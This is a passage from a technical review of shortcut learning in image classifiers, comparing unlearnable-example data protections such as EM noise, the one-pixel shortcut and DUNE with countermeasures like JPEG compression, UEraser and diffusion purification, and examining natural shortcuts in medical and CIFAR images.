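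The largest difference is that Alavi's groups contain reversed shortcuts, whereas clean test accuracy is measured on images with no planted shortcut. In the linear model, such an image has a positive margin of s_core, so the classifier gets it right however many shortcuts are uncovered. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10-S gets only 16.67% of these images right. The core feature is given in the linear model, but a real network has to learn it, and may not if the shortcuts reduce the loss first.

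One of Alavi's experiments supports this explanation. On the cat and dog images, retraining only the last layer of the standard network, with all four shortcuts covered, gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, apparently because the earlier layers contained too little information about the animals. The same retraining reached 95.7% on the Waterbirds images with a watermark, where the network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

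## How reliable shortcut-based data protection is

A protector can't revise images once they are published, so the trainer can later compress, filter or augment them with methods that did not exist at the time. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for published images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that robustness against an uninformed trainer is little evidence of robustness against an informed one. They find that most protections have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents.

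A protection is only as good as its result against the best training recipe. If it holds accuracy to 10% under nine recipes but a tenth reaches 85%, the trainer will use the tenth, which they can identify with a small set of clean, labelled images. Many papers report the average accuracy over several recipes, which can be low even when one recipe removes the protection completely.

Surviving Mixup, Cutout and CutMix is weak evidence that a data protection method is reliable. All three failed against the eight whole-image noises that Zhu and colleagues tested, but a trainer who wants to remove a shortcut can also filter out fine detail and change how the colour channels relate to each other, which none of the three does.

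### Compression and greyscale

Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS), a 2023 method, simply converts the training images to greyscale, saves them as low-quality JPEGs, or reduces the number of brightness levels.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform one to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. At quality 10, on a scale from 1 to 100, the standard step sizes for brightness run from 50 to 255, so any weight below 25 becomes zero. Random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel gives each wave pattern a typical weight of about 8, so most of the noise disappears, except where it pushes one of the photograph's own weights across a rounding boundary.

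JPEG should weaken the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) for the same reason it weakens faint noise. OPS changes one pixel by about 173 brightness steps on average, but JPEG spreads that change over all 64 wave patterns. The typical weight is 22 and the maximum is about 43, and most of these weights also round to zero.

For whole-image noise, the measurements agree. With ISS, Zhu and colleagues reached between 80.84% and 83.10% on all eight noises, compared with 82.71% on clean images treated the same way. The protection was practically gone, although the trainer also lost about 12 points relative to ordinary training on clean data. They then varied the JPEG quality (clean test accuracy in %):

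| Training images | Quality 6 | Quality 10 | Quality 20 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.52 | 83.12 | 86.57 | 88.17 |
| EM noise | 77.57 | 82.94 | 85.67 | 86.30 |
| Autoregressive noise | 78.89 | 82.83 | 86.68 | 88.41 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 76.39 | 79.38 | 81.59 | 81.50 |
| Low mutual information (MI-UE) | 77.55 | 81.93 | 85.26 | 84.99 |

At compression quality 6, models trained on images with any of the noises stay below 80% accuracy, but so do models trained on clean images, so the compression itself causes the low accuracy. Milder compression is better for the trainer, though some of the noise begins to survive it. The accuracy gap between clean images and images with NTGA noise grows from 2 points at quality 6 to almost 7 at quality 30.

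Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning the Unlearnable* that greyscale conversion is the best of the ISS operations against EM noise and its robust variant, REM, while JPEG is better against the other noises they tested. Copying a single colour channel into all three works about as well as averaging the channels. The class signal in EM noise therefore seems to lie mainly in the differences between channels, since a pattern within one channel would survive the copying.

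### Augmentation selected for high loss

Qin and colleagues' own method, UEraser, applies the principle of adversarial training to ordinary augmentations. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Make five randomly augmented versions.
2. Compute the current network's loss on each.
3. Train only on the version with the highest loss.

After 50 of the 200 passes through the data, the method switches to one random version per image, which saves computation. Each version is made by applying a cloud-like pattern of brightness and contrast, a random swap of the colour channels, and one random operation from a list much like RandAugment's. These changes can be far larger than 8/255 but usually leave the object recognisable.

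Selecting the augmented version with the highest loss favours versions without the shortcut, because a network that relies on the shortcut has almost no loss when it is present. If each random augmentation independently removes the shortcut 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of five versions lacks it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

UEraser raised accuracy on EM noise from 21.24% to 93.38%, close to the 93.66% it reached on clean images. Most of that gain came from the choice of operations. Without selection by loss, accuracy was 48.81% with the random operation alone, 69.24% with channel swaps added, and 90.78% with all three changes together. The gain from channel swaps fits the idea that EM noise works through colour differences. Selection by loss helped more against REM, raising accuracy from 85.49% to 91.02%.

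Qin and colleagues also tested whether a protector could prepare for UEraser by optimising EM noise through the same operations. UEraser still reached between 89.07% and 92.55% accuracy. Noise optimised through all three operations also protected less well under standard training, where accuracy was 44.26%, about twice the usual figure. Tripling the noise limit to 24/255 lowered UEraser's accuracy only to 84.59%.

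### Learning which augmentations to use

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace UEraser's three hand-picked operations with a search over up to 18. They first train a ResNet-18 on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. They then use gradient ascent to adjust the operations' probabilities and strengths to raise the frozen network's loss, with a penalty for changing the image too much. Training a new network with the resulting policy alone gave only about 25% accuracy, so they also adopted UEraser's selection by loss.

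They fitted one policy to EM noise and applied it to six protections. For comparison, they chose operations at random from the same search space (clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in %):

| Noise | Policy fitted to EM noise | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 80.00 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| Autoregressive | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| Self-ensemble (SEP) | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 |
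| Targeted adversarial (TAP) | 80.00 | 77.29 | 88.39 |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 |

UEraser reached between 83.88% and 90.21% without fitting. The fitted policy failed on autoregressive noise, which Dang and colleagues attribute to the fact that this noise, unlike EM noise, is not linearly separable. The first two figures for TAP are identical to those for EM noise, which may be a copying error.

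The failure on autoregressive noise is only weak evidence that the protection will hold, because a trainer has the protected images and can fit the policy to them directly. When Dang and colleagues did this for NTGA, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, but they had also added greyscale to the list of operations. They did not fit a policy to autoregressive noise.

The gradient search is less clearly worth the effort. On EM noise, it beat random choice by 2.7 points with a ResNet-18, but the two were nearly equal with a ResNet-50 (83.09% and 83.21%), and UEraser did better than both.

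### Purification and projection

Generative models can also clean the images before training. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. To purify a protected image, the trainer adds enough random noise to hide the planted pattern, then uses the model to remove both. The model restores what pictures usually look like, which doesn't include the pattern. AVATAR and LE work this way. D-VAE instead uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses the image into a compact code and reconstructs it, losing detail that the code can't hold. These methods need a suitable generative model, so they take more preparation than saving the images as JPEGs.

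Linear projection is simpler. The trainer fits a linear model to the protected images, and if the shortcut is linearly separable, the model learns it. The trainer then strips every image of the directions the model uses.

Zhu and colleagues tested all of these countermeasures on the same eight noises (clean test accuracy in %):

| Training images | UEraser | ISS | Projection | AVATAR | D-VAE | LE |
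|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.28 | 82.71 | 88.82 | 89.15 | 93.29 | 92.32 |
| EM | 91.41 | 82.78 | 71.70 | 86.62 | 91.42 | 90.93 |
| NTGA | 93.39 | 80.84 | 78.14 | 85.13 | 89.21 | 87.31 |
| Autoregressive | 93.32 | 82.79 | 84.69 | 88.38 | 91.11 | 89.75 |
| Robust EM (REM) | 69.63 | 82.59 | 29.61 | 86.28 | 86.38 | 90.14 |
| Stable (SEM) | 70.53 | 81.86 | 23.72 | 87.30 | 88.55 | 88.25 |
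| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 85.39 | 83.10 | 86.96 | 86.63 | 90.58 | 84.83 |
| Transferable (TUE) | 92.60 | 82.61 | 85.28 | 88.72 | 91.49 | 85.12 |
| Low mutual information (MI-UE) | 67.14 | 81.35 | 19.29 | 86.18 | 84.86 | 84.30 |

Every noise has at least one countermeasure that brings accuracy above 86%. The paper's own noise, MI-UE, is the most resistant, but AVATAR still brings accuracy to 86.18%, only three points below clean images given the same treatment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unlearnable examples may be inherently weak against such tailored countermeasures.

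### Countermeasures against a single pixel

All eight of these noises cover the whole image, and neither Dang, Sura and Xiong nor Qin and colleagues tested OPS. An exception is Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, who tried seven countermeasures on OPS and eleven other existing protections. The table gives four of the protections, including the class-wise blur CUDA (clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in %):

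| Countermeasure | EM noise | Autoregressive noise | OPS | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26 | 11.68 | 25.32 | 25.48 |
| Adversarial training | 69.72 | 83.80 | 40.28 | 49.32 |
| UEraser | 82.08 | 45.83 | 46.55 | 40.78 |
| Projection | 64.37 | 29.45 | 88.98 | 28.66 |
| Greyscale | 89.09 | 38.87 | 27.33 | 22.89 |
| JPEG | 78.91 | 81.33 | 80.87 | 43.31 |
| Diffusion purification (ECLIPSE) | 82.07 | 87.16 | 61.47 | 34.18 |
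| Random matrix transformation (COIN) | 19.49 | 33.67 | 79.09 | 72.02 |

JPEG works about as well against OPS as against faint noise, as expected from the rounding argument. Projection works even better, probably because a linear model can put nearly all its weight on the few altered positions, so removing its directions removes very little of the object. Greyscale leaves an odd bright or dark pixel in place. Diffusion purification recovers only 61.47%, perhaps because the random noise it adds is too weak to hide such a large change.

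CUDA resists most of these methods for a different reason. A slightly blurred photograph still looks natural, so compression and generative models do little to remove the blur. COIN, designed for this kind of shortcut, raises accuracy to 72.02%.

The UEraser row probably understates how well that method can work. It gives 45.83% for autoregressive noise, whereas Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Dang, Sura and Xiong all measured between 89% and 94%. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 passes, but Qin and colleagues found that even the version without loss selection needs more than 150. A poorly tuned countermeasure can make a protection look much stronger than it is. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 46.55% for OPS has a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs.

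Projection results for autoregressive noise also conflict, with 29.45% here and 84.69% in Zhu and colleagues' table. The lower figure is easier to explain, because a linear model can't detect a cue that isn't linearly separable.

Trainers can also change how the network learns without altering the images. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, observed that test accuracy rises for about three passes through the data before the network settles on the shortcut. Their method checks whether the network's internal features cluster too neatly by class. If they do, it returns the network to an earlier state and lowers the learning rates, starting with the earliest layers. They report that it breaks every protection they tested, including OPS. A protection designed to withstand every possible filter could therefore still fail against a method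 like this.

### Noise optimised through augmentations

Protectors have responded by including augmentation in the optimisation. In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the EM loss L(f(x + δ), y) with L(f(A(x + δ)), y), where A is an augmentation the trainer might use. For each class, they choose the operation that least changes the direction of the training gradient, assuming that a good augmentation preserves the data distribution. The network that guides the optimisation also has an extra module for relating distant parts of the image.

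Gong and colleagues' main test uses DeepAA, an automatic method that builds an augmentation policy one layer at a time. With a ResNet-18, DeepAA raised accuracy on EM noise from 25.08% to 56.05%. Gong and colleagues say they were the first to show that augmentation endangers such protections, but Huang and colleagues had reported a large gain from Mixup in 2021, and Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues also tested augmentations before ARMOR.

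ARMOR limited accuracy under DeepAA to 28.84%, although two other tables in the paper give 30.84% for what appears to be the same experiment. Under four other methods, including Mixup and a JPEG variant, accuracy was 16.13% to 22.91% with ARMOR and 31.17% to 44.00% with EM noise, so ARMOR was clearly better against general-purpose augmentation. Gong and colleagues did not test greyscale, UEraser or purification by generative models. Their JPEG variant left accuracy on clean images at 92.91%, so it was much gentler than the compression in ISS.

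Unlearnable examples were originally meant to protect personal photographs, so faces are an important test. On photographs of 200 people, when models were trained with DeepAA augmentation, ARMOR held accuracy to 23.10% with a noise limit of 16/255, but accuracy was 70.68% at the usual limit of 8/255. EM noise held accuracy to 42.63%. If EM noise was also limited to 8/255, as in the paper's general settings, it protected faces better than ARMOR did at that limit.

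### Faint noise with a tint

Wang and colleagues compared existing protections to test their own, DUNE, which combines two cues with different weaknesses. CIFAR-10-S does the same, but both of DUNE's cues cover the whole image. One is faint noise within 8/255, made separately for each image. The other is a tint, a constant amount added to each colour channel that is the same for every image of a class. DUNE optimises both cues to push the predictions of five saved versions of a network towards a wrong class, always the one three places later in the class list. The tint has no 8/255 limit, only a penalty for making the image look too different, so part of DUNE's strength may come from changing the images more.

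Testing each cue separately shows what each countermeasure removes (clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in %):

| Countermeasure | Noise only | Tint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 20.70 | 12.54 |
| Adversarial training | 77.50 | 28.96 | 24.41 |
| JPEG | 80.65 | 31.93 | 31.18 |
| Greyscale | 9.82 | 64.44 | 11.85 |
| COIN | 70.26 | 17.37 | 18.37 |

Adversarial training and JPEG compression disrupt the noise but not the tint, while greyscale conversion removes the tint but not the noise. The tint survives JPEG because a uniform shift changes only the weight of the uniform wave pattern, by eight times the shift. A tint of 10 brightness steps therefore changes that weight by 80, which is a full rounding step at quality 10. When both cues are present, none of these countermeasures gets above 32%.

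Wang and colleagues emphasise that models trained on DUNE-protected data average 23.29% accuracy across standard training and seven countermeasures. The highest accuracy, 57.49% under diffusion purification, is more relevant to someone protecting data. It is still a real advance over the 12 older protections. Under the most effective countermeasure against each, accuracy reached 72.02% for CUDA and exceeded 82% for all the others.

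A trainer who suspects a tint can get higher accuracy by combining methods. Wang and colleagues subtracted each image's average from every colour channel and then applied JPEG compression, which raised accuracy to 67.97%. The subtraction cancels a constant tint exactly, except where the tint has pushed pixel values to the limit of their range. JPEG removes most of the noise, so it is unclear why accuracy did not return to about 80%, as it did when older protections were treated the same way.

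DUNE's advantage is much smaller on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, UEraser reached 49.22% accuracy against DUNE and between 49.80% and 53.40% against four older protections. The weakest of those four leaves accuracy at 55.28% under standard training, so 49.22% may be close to what UEraser would reach without any protection in such a short training run. Training UEraser the same way on clean images would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that result.

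### What a proof could guarantee

Tests against known countermeasures can't rule out a better one, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. The best-known theorem, the upper bound behind adversarial training, favours the trainer. No comparable theorem could guarantee protection against every possible trainer, because the objects remain in the pictures and a trainer could still learn from them.

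A proof of protection therefore has to assume limits on what the trainer does. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers one such approach, provably unlearnable examples (PUE, 2025), which concerns how much a trainer can learn by recovering a network's parameters or when those parameters are uncertain. The survey classes PUE as white-box, meaning it assumes access to the network. Protectors rarely have this access, and a trainer who purifies the images or starts from another network may not meet the proof's assumptions.

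### Partly protected collections

Most experiments protect every training image, which is unrealistic for pictures collected from the web. Qin and colleagues found that EM noise and Yu and colleagues' block noise had a negligible effect when fewer than 40% of the images contained the noise, even under standard training.

Protecting every image of one class is more effective. Qin and colleagues added EM noise to all the truck images in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. A network trained on this data recognised only 40 of 1,000 clean truck test images and classified 674 as cars. It had learned to recognise trucks by the noise, so it assigned trucks without noise to the class that looked most similar. UEraser raised the number of trucks classified correctly to 898.

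For one person's photographs in a face recogniser, then, the share of that person's own pictures that have the shortcut should matter most. The number of other people who use the protection also matters. Gong and colleagues protected different numbers of the 200 people in their face dataset and trained with DeepAA (accuracy on the protected people in %):

| People protected | EM noise | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
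| 40 | 77.89 | 36.38 |
| 100 | 72.55 | 25.97 |
| 160 | 48.94 | 15.02 |

Without augmentation, EM noise held these figures to 9.77%, 1.11% and 0.01%. Both protections work worst when few people use them, so early adopters would benefit least. One possible reason is that the network learns general facial features from unprotected people and can then use those features to recognise protected people.

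There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. The survey lists 33 protections against training that do not target image generators, and it records only one as having been tested on systems its authors did not control. Dang, Sura and Xiong used only CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues shrank their ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. High-resolution photographs have many more pixels where noise can be added, but a filter can also remove more fine detail from them without damaging the object.

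### Pretrained networks

Nearly all of these experiments train a network from random parameters, but in practice people often start with one pretrained on millions of images. Such a network already has useful features for recognising objects before it sees the shortcut. Qin and colleagues continued training a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with EM noise, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Its accuracy on clean images was 66%, compared with about 22% for a network trained from scratch. Enlarging the images without pretraining gave 34%, so pretraining accounts for most of the gain. Pretraining, enlargement and UEraser together gave about 95%.

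An experiment by Dang, Hu and colleagues suggests why pretraining helps. They copied either the first two or the last two of a clean network's four main blocks into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on protected images. The network with the clean early blocks performed better on clean test images. Early layers that already respond to objects apparently pass less of the shortcut to later layers.

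However, pretraining does not always prevent a network from learning the shortcut. Wu and colleagues' network adopted the one-pixel shortcut (OPS) even after learning from clean CIFAR-10 images. The two results differ in the shortcut, the pretraining data and the training settings, so it is unclear whether OPS resists pretraining better than EM noise does.

Protectors have begun to design noise against trainers who start from strong pretrained features. One example is BAIT, which the survey lists among the protections published in 2026. A demanding test of such noise would combine a pretrained network with JPEG compression or UEraser, since a trainer can easily do the same. Qin and colleagues combined a pretrained network with UEraser and reached about 95% accuracy on data protected with ordinary EM noise.

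## Natural shortcuts and generalisation

A protector adds an easily learned cue to every image. Cues that occur in datasets by accident are missing from many images, usually predict the label less reliably, and can be hard to separate from the object. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that has to distinguish two stages of egg follicles in microscope pictures of rat ovaries. The stages differ in their layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage are also usually larger, and size alone is enough to classify 82% of the 1,507 pictures correctly. Size is neither a mark in one place nor a pattern over the whole picture, so we can't use the distinction between local and global cues to predict which augmentation would help.

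### Cues in only some of the images

Augmentation does less to weaken a shortcut when many training images already lack the cue. Cutout weakened the one-pixel shortcut by producing images without the pixel, which forced the network to learn from the object. Suppose a mark appears in only 30% of the images, and a mask hides it in a quarter of those. The share of images without the mark rises only from 70% to 77.5%, and the network was already learning about objects from the original 70%. Wherever the mark stays visible, it predicts the label as well as before.

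Dagaev and colleagues added their shortcuts at this rate for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The local shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global shortcut was a fixed mask of random noise for each class, with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. After ordinary training with either shortcut, a ResNet-56 had low accuracy on images with the other class's shortcut.

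They reduced this reliance by giving less weight to easy images, without any special augmentation:

1. Train a very small network, with a single layer of four filters before its classification layer.
2. Give each image the weight 1 − *p*, where *p* is the small network's probability for the correct class.
3. Train the ResNet-56 with each image's loss multiplied by its weight, after dividing the weights by their sum within the batch.

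The small network can learn a coloured line or a noise mask but little about cats, so images with a shortcut get a weight near zero. A simple classifier given only the weights correctly identified whether an image had the shortcut 91.5% of the time for the line and 90.4% for the noise. When a second ResNet-56 supplied the weights, the classifier's accuracy was 70%, the same as always answering "no shortcut". The ResNet-56 trained with the small network's weights had similarly high accuracy on test images with the right shortcut, the wrong one or none.

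The method worked on both shortcuts because it depends on how easy a cue is to learn, not on where the cue is. But it needs some images without the cue. If every image had a cue, as in the OPS data, all the weights would be about equally small and the division in step 3 would cancel them out. The benefit was smaller for classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network also learned something about the objects.

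### Squares and noise in medical images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, directly compared local and diffuse shortcuts. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and malignant lesions in skin photographs. They added one of three cues to the training images: random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a varying place. They compared the detection rate for diseased patients between test images in which the cue matched the diagnosis, as in training, and images in which it did not. The table gives this difference in percentage points for training data in which the cue always matched.

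| Training | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 78 | 84 |
| Mixup | 99 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 88 | 75 |
| Cutout | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 45 | 28 |
| CutMix | 99 | 50 | 13 | 100 | 36 | 12 |
| Rotation and flips | 96 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 16 | 52 |
| No cue in training | 13 | 2 | 2 | 41 | 6 | 5 |

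None of the augmentations helped much against the noise, but CutMix removed at least about half of the difference for every square. So for Cutout and CutMix, the division into local and global cues also holds on images very different from CIFAR-10's. Mixup had little effect on most of the cues. On clean test images, it did worse than standard training in all four experiments with squares, as expected if Mixup favours cues that vary little.

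Factors other than extent also differed. The noise ranged from 0 to 0.15 on each pixel, about five times the usual 8/255 limit, and if it was simply added, it also brightened the images. The networks may have relied on this change in brightness.

Cutout may have failed against the fixed square in X-rays because of where its mask lands. Boland and colleagues cite the Random Erasing paper for their Cutout, and Random Erasing hardly ever covers a corner. A fixed square near a corner would therefore almost always stay visible, while a moving one would often be covered. This explanation fits the skin results less well, because Cutout also considerably weakened the fixed-square shortcut in those images.

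Boland and colleagues also measured how well each model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the model trained on X-rays with the fixed square, rotation and flips raised this score on X-rays without any square from 0.599 to 0.711, not far below the 0.754 of a model that had never seen the square. Yet the difference in detection rates remained 98 points. The network had learned a good deal about lungs but still relied on the square whenever one was present, so testing only on X-rays without it would have made the augmentation look successful.

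Accidental cues are rarely as reliable as these. When the cue matched the diagnosis in only 75% of the training images, standard training gave differences of 39 and 20 points for the fixed and moving squares in X-rays, and 27 and 19 in skin images. Cutout reduced three of these figures by only two or three points, and the fourth by 13. CutMix reduced them by 12 to 25 points. This may be because Cutout only hides the square, while CutMix also pastes it into images of the other class, where it no longer predicts the whole label.

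The measurements for noise at this lower reliability are hard to interpret. In skin images, the difference was 25 points under standard training and between 27 and 47 with the four augmentations, but it was 41 for a model trained without any noise. Noise evidently makes lesions harder to recognise, so some of the difference is not caused by reliance on a shortcut.

Boland and colleagues' method reduced reliance on both kinds of cue. A teacher network trains on a shortcut-free fifth of the data, and a student network trains on the rest while matching the teacher's predictions at several depths. For the X-rays, the differences fell to 38 points for noise, 8 for the fixed square and 4 for the moving one. Matching only the final output was much less effective, leaving differences of 83, 66 and 42 points. The method requires knowing which images are free of the shortcut, which is often the hardest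 part when the cue is accidental.

They match several depths because the two kinds of cue seem to affect different parts of a network. The network was overconfident from its earliest layers with noise, but mainly in later layers with squares. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, is more cautious about such differences. Tsoy trained networks on clean and biased versions of three datasets and found that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, with early layers mostly encoding the shortcut and later ones mostly losing the core features. Where this happens also depends on the dataset and architecture, so a remedy aimed at particular layers may not transfer.

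### Medical cues that nobody planted

Whether a natural medical shortcut is local or global is often unclear. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output. For CheXpert, the source of the X-rays above, the regions linked to shortcut learning were scattered over much of the image. The paper describes it as uncertain whether the shortcut is diffuse. The network's task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which also varies in location, so the scattered regions could partly reflect the disease.

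If the shortcuts in X-rays are diffuse, the results for planted noise suggest that Cutout and CutMix will do little to reduce reliance on them. Augmentation can also fail to stop a network from responding to a small mark. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, put a small black box at a random place in every X-ray without pneumonia. Networks trained with and without augmentation both responded strongly to the box, over an area much larger than the box itself. The paper illustrates this with only two X-rays and does not measure how much the predictions changed.

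Bender and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate altered versions of the training images, and tested this augmentation on several kinds of cue. They used the follicle data as collected, but set the strength of the link between cue and label themselves in the other four datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over four groups of images, one for each combination of class and cue, so a model that follows only the cue scores 50%.

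| Cue | Standard (%) | Diffusion augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag in the corner of a portrait | 51.3 | 63.1 |
| Brightness of the background behind a square | 51.1 | 54.9 |
| Gender, when the task is hair colour | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Hospital differences such as staining, in tissue slides | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Follicle size | 65.9 | 65.9 |

The corner tag is the most local cue and the only one with a large gain. The result for staining, which affects the whole picture, did not change with augmentation. However, three results are identical to the last digit with and without augmentation, which is unlikely if the networks differed. Perhaps the selection procedure kept the original model in those cases. Bender and colleagues did not test Mixup, Cutout or RandAugment.

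Their own method raised all five scores, to between 78.7% and 94.5%. It alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, then a person or another model judges whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This can deal with a cue such as size because it relies on that judgement of the object, rather than on a fixed list of image operations that must include the right change.

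### Background colour in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 also contains natural cues, such as blue sky behind aeroplanes. Chiu, Chen and Ma, in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, had people sort the 20,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by background colour, into seven colours and a group for everything else. For each class they computed the standard deviation of accuracy across the colour groups, weighting each group by its size. They then combined the classes by taking the square root of the average squared value. If background colour made no difference, this spread would be small. A ResNet-18 gave these results:

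| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 spread (points) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.16 | 2.24 | 78.52 | 12.24 |
| Mixup | 95.96 | 2.17 | 77.91 | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.94 | 1.91 | 78.21 | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.17 | 1.91 | 78.87 | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.82 | 2.11 | 78.57 | 11.74 |

All four augmentations left most of the spread in place, and Cutout and CutMix slightly increased it on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on ImageNet did not remove the gaps between colour groups either. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on background colour and that common augmentations do not correct this.

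Much of the spread could be chance, though. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so colour groups average about 125 images each. If a network is right 95% of the time whatever the background, chance alone produces a spread of about 1.8 points between groups. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, chance produces a spread of up to about 11 points. Subtracting the expected variance from the CIFAR-10 figures leaves a spread of about 1.3 points for standard training, 1.4 for Mixup, and 1.0 each for Cutout and CutMix. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

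They also support the measure with a correlation of −0.89 between the spread and accuracy across training methods. But chance would produce some negative correlation even if no network used the background, because random variation between groups shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

A real gap between colour groups also doesn't prove reliance on colour, because a white aeroplane against white cloud is hard for both people and networks to detect. Changing the background while keeping the object the same would be a better test. The paper's augmentation comes close to this during training by using a generative model to change an image's overall style while trying to preserve its content. One version reduced the CIFAR-10 spread to 1.65 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

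### Texture and frequency

Texture usually extends over the whole object and often the whole picture, so it resembles a global cue. A texture cue planted in the training data can be extremely strong. Dagaev and colleagues repainted small ImageNet pictures from 200 classes, giving each class its own artistic style. A ten-layer ResNet trained on them scored 88.0% on repainted test images and 0.5% on ordinary ones, which is chance. The same architecture trained on ordinary pictures scored 41.4%.

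Natural texture is harder to study because it partly belongs to the object. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people compare each ImageNet validation image with three typical images of its class and note how it differed, for instance in pose, background, colour or texture. They trained ResNet-50 networks with different strengths of three augmentations and examined which differences were common among the networks' mistakes. Blurring the training images made unusual textures less common among the mistakes but unusual poses more common. Random colour changes made the networks relatively better with unusual colours and lighting but relatively worse with unusual poses.

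They interpret these results as side effects, in which an augmentation helps with one kind of variation and harms another. However, the analysis assigns each image a single main difference, so the shares of mistakes must add up to 100%. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes, 30 on unusual colours and 30 on unusual poses. If an augmentation prevents ten of the colour mistakes and changes nothing else, poses now account for 30 of 90 mistakes, or 33%. The network would seem to have become worse with poses, even though it still makes only 30 mistakes on them. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would show whether the harm is real.

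Networks can also rely on frequency shortcuts, small sets of spatial frequencies that are enough to recognise a class. Each frequency is a wave pattern that covers the whole image, so such a cue is narrow in frequency but global in space. A single pixel is local in space, but its energy spreads evenly over all frequencies. Whether a cue counts as local therefore depends on whether the image is described in pixels or frequencies. Cutout leaves the wave visible outside the mask, but a frequency filter can remove it completely.

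In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) base an augmentation on this. They take a trained network and remove frequencies one at a time from the images of a class, keeping those whose removal hurts accuracy too much. This gives a map of the frequencies the network needs for that class. During training, they filter some of the images to leave only the frequencies on another class's map. A truck may then appear with only the frequencies typical of frogs but keep the label "truck", which makes those frequencies a less reliable sign of "frog".

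Filtering half of the training images hardly changed a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (92.15% to 92.10%), but raised its accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other damage from 77.49% to 81.40%. AugMix, which aims only at variety, reached 83.47% on the damaged images, and the two methods together reached 84.56%. These scores do not directly measure reliance on the frequencies in the maps, because a network might cope better with blur just from having trained on filtered images. A direct test would add one class's frequencies to images of another and count how often the network's answer changes.

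### Backgrounds and adversarial training

Adversarial training removed the effect of faint whole-image noise, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it increased reliance on other cues that cover a large area, such as backgrounds.

Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from core features and spurious ones. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the model's weights are θ. If an attacker can change the features by up to ε in the norm ℓp, the average squared error under attack is

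c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁². Adversarial training therefore adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size. Against an ℓ1 attack the penalty depends on the largest weight, against an ℓ2 attack on the square root of the sum of squares, and against an ℓ∞ attack on the sum of the absolute values.

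In a simplified case, one core feature and one background feature always agree, so the model can make the same predictions from either or both. If the background feature is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature.

| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ on each, equal scale | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
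| ⅓ on a background three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

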